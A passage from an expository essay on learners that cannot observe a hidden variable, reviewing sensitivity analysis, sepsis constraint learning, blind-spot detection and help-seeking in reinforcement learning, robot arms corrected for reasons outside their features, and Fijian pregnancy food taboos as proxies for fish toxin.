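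Sensitivity analysis works backwards from the result and asks how strong an omitted variable would have to be to account for it. Benac and colleagues see their own work as continuing this tradition, and cite three examples. In a 2005 study of Catholic schools, Altonji, Elder and Taber used the influence of recorded variables as a guide to that of unrecorded ones. Oster (2019) examined how far an estimate moves as recorded variables enter the analysis, taking into account how much of the outcome they explain. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) introduced a "robustness value", which anyone can calculate from ordinary regression output:

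RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom).

The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of patients. With t = 4 and 1,600 degrees of freedom, f is 0.1 and RV is about 9.5%. A hidden variable that explained 9.5% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome would be just strong enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

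These methods need a recorded outcome, but they don't need the doctors to be right. They also answer a different question from the one Benac and colleagues ask. A sign that changes every doctor's decision but has no bearing on survival would require large adjustments but cause no omitted-variable bias. The analyst still has to judge how strong a hidden variable could plausibly be. In intensive care, the recorded variables may be a poor guide because most of them come from monitors and laboratories, while a bedside sign may reach the doctor in another way.

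### Constraints learned from sepsis records

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024; published in an IEEE journal in 2025) infers treatment constraints from hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The paper covers doses of fluid and vasopressors. It represents the patient's state with 48 indicators, and each time step covers four hours.

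Unsafe treatments could not be tried on patients, so Fang and colleagues trained a model to imitate the doctors and predict each patient's next readings. They then used it to generate treatment sequences with an unusually high target reward, reasoning that it would have to break the doctors' constraints to reach that target. A second network learned a cost that is low for the doctors' sequences and high for the generated ones.

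They noticed that doctors gave different vasopressor doses to patients in the same recorded state, and attributed the difference to the patients' histories. Their cost function therefore depends on earlier readings and treatments as well as current ones. This helps with the crackles only if those readings or treatments reflect them.

The learned cost rises with mortality, with lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) and with a standard score of organ failure. Fang and colleagues take the link with mortality as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of the doctors' decisions, but it could equally reflect how ill the patients were. A severity score would show the same link with mortality, yet it would not distinguish a safe dose from an unsafe one for the same patient, which a constraint on treatment has to do.

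They also report that the cost captures "hidden variables". The reward function leaves out the two they tested, average blood pressure and NEWS2 (a warning score that combines vital signs), but the learner can observe both. Average blood pressure is one of the 48 indicators, and the learner also has the main readings that go into NEWS2.

The policy trained with the learned cost never gave more than 0.11 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Fang and colleagues report that typical doses run from 0.1 to 0.2 and that doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. They consider the lower doses safer because high doses are associated with high mortality. However, doctors give the highest doses to patients in the deepest shock, often after lower doses have failed. A cap of 0.11 may protect some patients from an excessive dose and leave others without enough of the drug to keep their blood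 pressure up.

Their main measure of success does not settle this. They drew equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, selected the half whose treatment came closest to the policy's recommendation, and calculated what percentage had survived. Chance would give 50%. For vasopressor doses, the policy scored 65.2% with the learned cost and 62.5% with no cost. With a hand-written limit that led it to give almost no vasopressor, it still scored 59.9%, probably because the patients whose treatment it matched most closely were those who hardly needed the drug.

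Doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient is, which can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates learned policies for stroke treatment on a registry of 129,000 patients, warns that when researchers use an observed outcome as the reward, the reward can be confounded too. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that cautious learning algorithms, which stay close to the recorded treatments, limit guesses about untried treatments but cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not determine. It recommends repeating the analysis under different assumptions about unmeasured confounding.

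Researchers can also write the constraints down instead of inferring them. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) takes its rules from published sepsis guidelines. One rule is not to give high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluid. The doctors in its data broke the rules in 7.9% of cases, and its best constrained policy did so in 5.3%. Written rules are easier to read and dispute than a constraint encoded in a neural network. But a doctor who hears crackles in the lungs, withholds fluid and starts a high dose of vasopressor has broken the rule for a good reason. The policy's lower rate may therefore reflect fewer mistakes, fewer justified exceptions, or both.

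## A driving simulator that does not represent ambulances

A learner that cannot tell two patients apart could ask a doctor before treating either, but only if it knew they might differ. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) try to teach a learner when to ask for help, even though it cannot observe what makes a situation dangerous.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, it cannot distinguish a situation with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training would not help, even on real roads, because the car would still have to choose a single action for both situations. The researchers therefore leave the driving policy unchanged and train a separate model to predict where it may go wrong. They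 tested this in two simple computer games, not in a driving simulator or on a road.

### One bad report outweighs many good ones

As before, let x be what the learner observes and h be what it cannot observe. Let π be the policy from the simulator. Then x is a blind spot if π(x) is unacceptable for at least one value of h that can occur with x.

One report of an unacceptable action therefore proves that x is a blind spot, but no number of good reports can prove that x is safe. If one in 100 vehicles that come up behind the car is an ambulance, the car will still get 100 good reports in a row 37% of the time. The chance of getting only good reports falls to 5% after about 300 reports.

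In the station, one crossing on a dry day forced the learner to drop its ban on red mats, despite nine detours around them. A blind-spot learner would still warn about the mat after that crossing, as long as someone had once confirmed that crossing the mat was dangerous.

The definition does not account for how common the hazard is. Taken literally, it makes almost every stretch of road a blind spot, since an ambulance could turn up anywhere. A learner that asked for help at every blind spot would then almost never drive alone.

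### Collecting and combining the reports

The demonstrator can give feedback in several ways. With corrections, the learner acts and the demonstrator interrupts when the learner is about to do something unacceptable. With demonstrations, the demonstrator acts and the learner notes where it would have acted differently. With reviewed demonstrations, the demonstrator also says which of those alternative actions would have been unacceptable.

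All of this feedback contains what Ramakrishnan and colleagues call state-representation noise, meaning that a dangerous observation can receive many good reports because the hazard was absent on those occasions. Plain demonstrations also contain action-mismatch noise, in which a difference between the learner and the demonstrator is a false alarm. For example, two drivers may both pass a parked van safely but in different ways.

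Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the reports using the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a form of expectation maximisation. The algorithm initially sets each observation's probability of being a blind spot to its share of bad reports. From these probabilities it estimates how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe observations each produce a bad report. It then uses those rates to revise the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

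Suppose the algorithm's final estimates are that 10% of observations are blind spots and that a blind spot produces a bad report 20% of the time. With corrections, a safe observation never produces a bad report, and the algorithm assumes this. Ten good reports then lower the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 1.2%, and a single bad one raises it to 100%. With plain demonstrations, suppose that safe observations also produce bad reports 5% of the time. One bad report and nine good ones now give a probability of 8.6%, slightly below the initial 10%. So a single bad report proves that an observation is a blind spot only if it comes from direct feedback on the learner's own action.

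Ramakrishnan and colleagues next train a classifier on the combined labels, so that the learner can also estimate the risk of observations it has not encountered. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could score well by calling everything safe, so they repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are equally common. They then set the warning threshold so that the share of warnings in held-out data matches the estimated share of blind spots. When an observation's estimated risk is above the threshold, the learner asks the demonstrator what to do and does it.

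### Results in two games

In Catcher, the learner moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the version that represents the real world, some of the fruit on the right of the screen is bad, and there is a 100-point penalty for being directly under it. In Flappy Bird, the learner steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Some of the pipes are copper, and flying high near these carries the same penalty. The learner cannot observe the type of fruit or the metal, but the demonstrator, another program, can.

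A strict demonstrator accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to actions that were much worse than the best. The table shows the results with the lenient demonstrator, which is probably more like a human supervisor. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots that the classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 on new observations | Flappy Bird: reward | Flappy Bird: how often the learner asked |
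| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct feedback in random situations | 0.70 | – | – |
| Comparison of actions in random situations | 0.83 | – | – |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Feedback on random situations produced the best classifiers, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues included it only for comparison, since people do not give feedback that way. Corrections did best among the realistic options, though the learner still scored far below one that always asked.

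With reviewed demonstrations, the learner did worse than if it had never asked the demonstrator, although the review had made its reports more accurate. The demonstrator flies low as it approaches a copper pipe, where the learner would fly higher. According to the review, flying higher is still acceptable at that point, so the learner does not ask. It then climbs to heights that no demonstration covered. With plain demonstrations, the learner treats the same difference as a warning. This is a false alarm, but it leads the learner to ask, and the demonstrator tells it to stay low, which keeps it out of the dangerous region. With the strict demonstrator, which accepted no such deviations, reviewed demonstrations worked about as well as corrections.

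A good demonstrator avoids bad fruit, so its demonstrations contain few situations near any. Corrections happen closer to the fruit, but the demonstrator still intervenes before the learner reaches the worst places. In a longer paper, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) try two remedies. They estimate where the learner would have gone next without the correction, and mark those situations as dangerous too. They also add some corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations. Both remedies improved the learner's reward in both games.

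They also tested a demonstrator in Catcher that picked at random among acceptable actions. Its behaviour was more varied, and the accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48% to 93%, but the learner's reward fell from 45 to −10. The learner now underestimated how common blind spots were, set its threshold too high, and asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%.

The demonstrators in both papers were programs that responded instantly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect people to react more slowly, which may lead a learner to attribute a correction to the wrong action.

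### What a warning based on a proxy costs

The classifier can warn about new situations only if some observed variable tends to accompany the hidden hazard. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state this assumption. In their example, the learner cannot tell an ambulance from a big white car, and they suggest that size or colour might indicate an emergency vehicle. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right, so position can indicate the hazard. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, the learner would have to ask about almost every fruit or about none.

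The warning therefore relies on a proxy, as the ban on red mats did. Unlike the ban, which applies whether the floor is wet or dry, the warning lets someone who can see the floor decide.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles come up behind a car, and 100 of them are ambulances. Eighty of the ambulances are large and white, and so are 400 of the other vehicles. The car can query a remote operator, who always answers correctly and in time. Each query carries a penalty of 1, and each failure to pull over for an ambulance carries a penalty of 200.

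| When the car asks | Questions | Ambulances missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| For every vehicle | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| For large white vehicles | 480 | 20 | 4,480 |
| For large white vehicles, where only 10 of the 100 ambulances are large and white | 410 | 90 | 18,410 |

In the third row, the 400 needless questions add only 400 to the total, while the 20 missed ambulances add 4,000. Failing to ask is as bad as having no warning system, because the car carries on as it was trained to in the simulator. In the last row, the proxy has nearly stopped working, perhaps because the car has moved to a city with yellow ambulances. The operator still gets almost as many questions as before and may not notice the change.

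The car should ask whenever the probability of an ambulance is above 1/200, or 0.5%. That probability is 17% for large white vehicles and 0.2% for the rest, so the car should ask only about the large white ones. If the penalty for missing an ambulance were 1,000, the threshold would drop to 0.1%, so the car should ask about every vehicle and the proxy would be useless.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, and their classifier gives needless questions and missed blind spots equal weight. The calculation also requires the chance that an ambulance is there now, but their classifier estimates the chance that an observation is ever dangerous.

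### Overlooked by the machine or by the person

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) simulated a motorway in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. Their learner trained without ambulances, and a second program, standing in for a human driver, trained without trucks, so each had blind spots where the other drove well. The method predicts the risk of each driver and gives control to the one with the lower risk. It scored almost as well as the best possible way of sharing control.

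This learner could observe ambulances, however. Its inputs included the position of the nearest ambulance in each lane, but it had learned to ignore these inputs because the simulator contained no ambulances. The method finds such neglected variables by checking which ones help to predict the human's actions. When the researchers skipped this step, the learner treated red trees as a sign of danger, because the trees in its simulator had been green, and it left all the driving to the human. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that if a car lacks a proper ambulance detector, even a noisy variable that picks out 30% of ambulances would allow it to hand over control in those cases.

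An observer can also work out what somebody else fails to see. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) assumes an observer who knows the full situation and the right action, and watches another person or program make mistakes. The method calculates how well each set of variables that the actor might be missing would explain the actor's behaviour, allowing for some random slips, and then compares the explanations. After 100 observations of a program that collected green objects and was supposed to avoid red ones, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the program could not see colour.

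The researchers also asked volunteers to prepare dishes from memory in a kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 7% of actions were errors involving these two ingredients, and another 17% were other errors. Despite the other errors, the method picked out exactly the salt and the sugar about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess.

An engineer who knows about ambulances could use this method to discover that a car does not recognise them. The car could not use the method on itself, because the calculation requires the variable the car lacks. However, some robots can detect when their own variables explain a person's corrections badly.

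### Deciding when to ask

In many newer methods, the learner asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a learner can eventually perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some errors are irreparable. The learner asks if the mentor has never chosen the intended action in a sufficiently similar state. The proof relies on "local generalization", which means that following advice for one state while in another reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two states.

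The car represents a road with an ambulance exactly as it represents the same road with a white van, so the distance between the two is zero. Once the mentor has told it to drive on in front of the van, it has no reason to ask again when it meets the ambulance. Local generalization fails here, and Plaut and colleagues point out that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without it. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. That option would not protect the car either, because the ambulance looks familiar.

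A robot can also ask for help when it stops making progress. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to predict how well it would explore alone and how much a person's help would achieve. In a study with 20 people, the robot sent 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 under a fixed rule that sent alerts when the robot was stuck or slow. It also explored more ground (678 m² vs. 596 m²), and more of its alerts led to useful help (63% vs. 47%).

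This works because a stuck robot can detect that it is stuck. A car that ignores an ambulance keeps moving, so it gets no similar signal that something is wrong. The robot also took 11 seconds on average to start moving again after an alert, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 330 m in that time. Handing a decision to a human is therefore easier when the learner can safely stop and wait.

A needless question does more harm when several agents share one person, because it can delay an answer that another agent needs. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show that no ranking of questions based on each agent's situation alone is always best. Their policy accounts for how each pair of tasks would delay each other, and in simulations it reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

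The agents in that model can identify what information they lack. In one example, a coding agent asks which time zone defines a business day. A car with no variable for ambulances cannot ask whether one is behind it, only what to do. If the operator replies "pull over" without saying why, the reply gives the car no information about the next white vehicle.

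## A robot arm corrected for a reason it has no feature for

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) opens with a robot arm carrying a cup across a kitchen. A person beside the robot pushes the arm down. The person wants cups to stay close to the table, perhaps because a shorter fall is less likely to break them. The robot has the table's location and avoids hitting it, but its designers did not include height above the table among the things a person might care about.

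The arm lacks a feature for height, much as the car lacked a variable for ambulances. But someone is reacting to what the arm does, and it can check how well its own features account for that reaction. (The arm learns costs to trade off against one another, not hard constraints, but a missing variable misleads both kinds of learner in the same way.)

### Comparing explanations without testing any of them

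The robot has a set of hypotheses about what the person wants. Each hypothesis θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the cost of a path ξ is θ·Φ(ξ), the weighted sum of the path's feature values. Many methods assign a probability to every hypothesis and revise it after each demonstration. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the hypothesis that fits a demonstration best gains probability even if they all fit it badly.

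Suppose the robot has features only for path length and closeness to a laptop, and can take three paths:

| Path | Length cost | Laptop cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0 | 1 |
| Wide detour | 1 | 0 |
| Low over the table | 1 | 0.6 |

It considers two hypotheses, that the person cares only about length or only about the laptop. In fact the person cares about height and demonstrates the low path. The robot uses the same model of how people choose routes as Scobee and Sastry, with costs in place of rewards and an extra number β:

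P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z,

β controls how reliably people choose the best path. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes.

Most methods fix β in advance. With β = 5, someone who cared only about length would take the low path 0.7% of the time, and someone who cared only about the laptop would take it 4.7% of the time. If the robot starts with the hypotheses equally likely, one demonstration of the low path raises its probability that the person cares only about the laptop to 88%, and three raise it to 99.7%, even though such a person would take the wide detour about 95% of the time.

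Bobu and colleagues treat β as unknown and call it situational confidence. After each demonstration, the robot updates a joint probability for θ and β:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β).

They fix the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

In the example, β can be 0, 1 or 5, and the three values start out equally likely. After three demonstrations of the low path, the probability that β is 5 has dropped to 0.1%, and the probability of the laptop hypothesis is only 57%. The most likely β is 0 under both hypotheses. If the most likely β is below some threshold under every hypothesis, a robot can infer that its features probably do not cover what the person cares about. Fisac and colleagues had earlier used the same idea in their drone.

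Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could respond to the alarm by stopping to ask, and that in other settings it could ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction would be dangerous if the person was pushing the arm away from a hazard the robot could not detect.

### Demonstrations with a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. They analysed the recordings with three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

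In 10 of the 12 demonstrations where people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot's confidence (β) in the right hypothesis was high. It was low for every hypothesis when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for.

In a third test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. This time the robot had a feature for the goal, but a single demonstration did not clearly identify it. The robot's formula added up the distance from the table at every moment, so the best path dropped to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together did point to the right hypothesis.

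A low β can therefore mean that the robot has the right feature and a poor model of how people act on it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this case from a missing feature. Benac and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in hospital records that were already complete, whereas a robot can ask the person next to it.

### Pushes while the robot works

A push gives the robot less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to interpret it almost immediately. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

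β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of joints the push can act on and λ is the weight the model gives to the person's effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, β is 3.5 if the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the gentlest one 9, but β is 0.5 if the gentlest one has a squared size of only 3. Someone who twists the arm's wrist to level a cup may also lower the cup slightly, but a light downward push would have lowered it with much less effort, which suggests that the person was trying to do something else.

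The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, using pushes that 12 other people had made for known reasons. It then scales its update by that probability, so it barely changes its weights after a push that its features don't explain.

In the main user study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks, with β either fixed or estimated. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and tilted it in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired path beforehand, so they were all trying to teach the same one.

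When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001) and made its weights shift less. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because estimating β keeps a robot with no feature for tilt from learning something false about height, but does not let it learn to hold the cup upright.

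### When a known feature fits fairly well

Bobu and colleagues also repeated the test in which people kept the cup away from their bodies, but with the person in a different starting position. Some of the paths now happened to stay clear of the laptop too. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest way around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and one of those demonstrations produced low confidence in every hypothesis. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence stayed low, though the robot slightly favored the laptop hypothesis.

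The three-path example shows how gradual the change is. Suppose the laptop stands in different places, so that the low path comes less close to it. The person still cares only about height and demonstrates the low path ten times:

| Laptop cost of the low path | Probability that the person cares about the laptop | Likeliest β if so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 1 |
| 0 | 98.5% | 5 |

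In the first row, the robot can detect that something is missing. In the second, the most likely explanation is that the person wants to protect the laptop but is careless about it. In the third, the robot has found a proxy that fits the corrections perfectly, just as "avoid red mats" fitted the detours in the station. If someone then takes the laptop away, the robot has no reason to keep the cup low, and because its β is high, it has no reason to ask.

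The second row illustrates what Bobu and colleagues call perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. When the available features explain a person's input fairly well, the robot treats the unexplained part as noise. Adding features makes this more likely, because some combination of them will nearly always come close to explaining the input. The robot would then need many varied inputs to rule out every wrong hypothesis, and those inputs would have to separate the real reason from the proxy. In the experiment, the people who ignored the laptop did so by chance. If everyone had gone around it, 12 demonstrations would have made the robot more confident in the wrong reason.

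Situational confidence is a limited safeguard because it works best when the known features fit badly, while a learner is most likely to adopt a proxy when they fit well.

### What a 90% confidence level promises

A learned constraint can also be uncertain because there were few demonstrations to learn from. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by letting the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then aims to return a constraint that is, with that probability, at least as strict as the true one.

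For each possible path, the method estimates the share of people who would judge it safe. It represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. These act like counts of evidence for and against the path, and a neural network produces them by comparing the path with each demonstration. At a 90% confidence level, the method uses the value that the true share has a 90% chance of reaching or exceeding. This cautious estimate is about 0.59 with eight points of evidence for a path and two against, and about 0.74 with 80 for and 20 against. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level. If the constraint is so strict that the agent earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

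In a test with a simulated walking robot and 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 70%, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% for four of five simulated robots. However, a 70% chance that a constraint is strict enough does not mean that 70% of runs will be safe. The paper's stated limitations include the lack of any guarantee against violations and the assumptions that the reward is known and the experts never make mistakes.

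The guarantee also covers only constraints the learner can express in its own features. Suppose the evidence about crossing the mat in the station is eight to two in favour because the floor is usually dry. Ten times as many recordings would make the learner more certain of the average and loosen its rule, as in the calculation above. But anyone who could see the floor on a wet day would judge the crossing unsafe. The confidence level accounts for having too few demonstrations, but not for a missing variable.

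### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β prompts the robot to ask the person for "feature traces", which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

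A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each state s a value between 0 and 1. It is trained on the order of the states in each trace, using

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs, so a few traces can be enough. The training also pushes all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. The robot then adds φ to its features and uses it to reinterpret the push that its original features could not explain.

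In three tasks with a real arm, this produced rewards closer to the true one than a network that learned from full demonstrations did. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The researchers had told them what to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify the feature behind their own corrections. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, and with abrupt ones such as constraints, which matters for prohibitions because many have a sharp boundary.

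A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also works without an initial correction. The person teaches each feature separately and then shows how to combine them.

One drawback is that every trace has to begin in the situation the robot should avoid. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by collecting traces in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hold a cup over a laptop without doing damage.

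Traces can also mislead the learner, because moving an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from everything beside the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) instead has the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. The researchers tested this with a harmless cup next to the laptop. None of the models trained only on arm movements connected the feature to the laptop, and all marked the area where the two objects had first stood. When the traces came from moving the laptop, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. The researchers generated these traces themselves and have not yet tested how other people would edit a scene.

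### Asking about features the robot already has

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations provide little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies. People who pay attention to a cup's distance from a laptop keep it fairly steady, so wide variation suggests they were indifferent or distracted. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

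Twelve people tried this with a real arm. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. The reward fell by 0.018 when people were asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when they were first shown the robot's current behaviour. Much of the advantage came from how the method weighted the new demonstrations, and the differences were no longer significant when all three conditions used the same weighting.

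In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show two paths and ask which the person prefers. The robot discards what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected features and chooses questions that will supply the missing information. In simulation, the results after five questions were on average 13% better than with a standard method. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way and telling people which feature to attend to each helped significantly.

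Both methods start from a list of candidate features. They can detect that people paid too little attention to the laptop, but they cannot generate a question about height if height is not on the list, just as the car could not generate one about ambulances.

### Features that the sensors cannot supply

The arm in the opening scene could learn about height because it already had the necessary measurements. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues gave their network 27 numbers, the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. Height above the table can be calculated from these numbers, though nobody had written down the formula. The network can't learn whether a cup is open or closed from any number of traces, because those positions don't determine it.

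Ngui and colleagues tested this case with a robot that had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The older feature-trace method received no information about the lid and learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two newer models that received this information came close to zero error for the closed cup. The researchers entered it by hand, along with labels such as "fragile" and "hot". A robot in a kitchen would need a camera or another sensor to supply it.

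A low β does not show whether the robot needs a new function or a new sensor. An engineer could teach the robot the feature and then check β again on fresh corrections. If people push the arm away from the laptop when the cup is open but let it pass when the cup is closed, a feature based on position will still not explain their behaviour well, which points to a missing measurement. But if every cup in the lesson and the check was open, distance from the laptop will explain the corrections well and β will be high. The robot will then carry closed cups around the laptop too, which only wastes time. If every cup was closed and people let the arm pass, β will also be high, and the robot will carry an open cup over the laptop.

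## Fijian food taboos and the copying of unexplained rules

People who push a robot arm away from a laptop know what they are protecting. By contrast, pregnant women on Yasawa Island, in north-western Fiji, avoid moray eels, barracuda and several other kinds of seafood but disagree about what harm eating them would do. Henrich and Henrich (2010) argue in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* that the taboos protect women and their babies from a poison that nobody in the villages can detect.

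The poison causes an illness called ciguatera. A microscopic organism that lives on seaweed around dead coral produces the poison, which builds up along the food chain, so the most dangerous fish tend to be large predators. People who eat a toxic fish may suffer diarrhoea, joint pain and tingling, and cool water can feel burning on their skin. The worst symptoms last about a week, and others can last a month. The poison can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich, in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, note that only complex and often unreliable laboratory tests can identify a toxic fish, so a cook cannot tell whether a fish is toxic.

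### What women avoid, and when

Henrich and Henrich worked in three villages of 100 to 250 people, who get most of their protein from reef fish. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58% remembered having had fish poisoning, about twice each on average. Fijian women then interviewed mothers in private, 70 about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding. Each mother first listed the foods she avoided and then went through a checklist of 17 foods, some toxic and some harmless.

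Nearly nine in ten or more said they avoided each of the five toxic items on the checklist during pregnancy: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Most also named red snapper, another highly toxic fish, which was not on the checklist. Fewer than 5% avoided staples such as yams, cassava and fruit. The taboos on some foods were much weaker during breastfeeding:

| Food | Women avoiding it in pregnancy | Women avoiding it while breastfeeding |
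| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea turtle | 90% | 30% |
| Shark | 87% | 52% |
| Octopus | 37% | 13% |
| Porcupine fish | 20% | 7% |
| Freshwater eel | 19% | 5% |

Henrich and Henrich suggest that breastfeeding women relax the taboos on the least toxic of the five because they need more food, though they admit that they devised this explanation after seeing the data. Keeping the taboos is a sacrifice, since villagers prize turtle and moray eel and eat all these animals at other times. The commonly forbidden kinds make up 17% of the spear-fishing catch by weight, even though spear fishermen avoid sharks and barracuda.

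### How much poisoning the taboos may prevent

Hardly any women ignore the taboos, so Henrich and Henrich compared different periods in the same women's lives instead of comparing women who keep the taboos with women who don't. They relied on the memories of 75 mothers, who had had 269 pregnancies in total.

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | – |
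| Whole pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

The taboos reportedly cut women's risk of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The 30% figure matches the result for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which are a fairer test than the whole pregnancy because many women find the smell of fish disgusting in the first three months and avoid all of it, whatever the taboos.

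On average, the women had spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference, they prevent about 0.27 poisonings per woman. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about these periods may be responsible, but they point out that breastfeeding women need more food and often crave fish, which should have raised the rate.

The poisoning rate is lowest during breastfeeding, even though the taboos are weaker then. Eating shark and turtle again may add little risk, because none of the 43 people who named the fish behind their most recent poisoning named either one. Pregnant women are also more susceptible to toxins, which could keep their rate higher despite the stricter taboos.

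### The kind of fish as a proxy

The taboos apply to kinds of fish, but the danger depends on how much toxin a particular fish contains. Most moray eels and barracuda carry too little to make anyone ill. The kind of fish is therefore a proxy for the toxin, as the red mat was for water. Some women also avoid any fish so big that the cook has to slice it with a bush knife. Size is more directly related to the danger because the toxin builds up in large predators, and a rule about size can cover unfamiliar species.

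Unlike the travellers in the station, who could see the water, a mother on Yasawa knows no more about the toxin in a given fish than her daughter does. Her rule uses variables that the daughter can observe, so the daughter can copy it without losing any of its protection. The daughter also copies its mistakes, so she will give up many harmless fish and may still eat a toxic fish of a kind the taboos don't cover.

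The taboos could do harm if the toxin moved to other species. A woman who replaces the forbidden 17% of the catch with more of everything else eats about 21% more of the other kinds. If the toxin disappeared from the forbidden species and turned up in surgeonfish, the largest part of the spear-fishing catch, women who kept the taboos would run a greater risk than women who ignored them.

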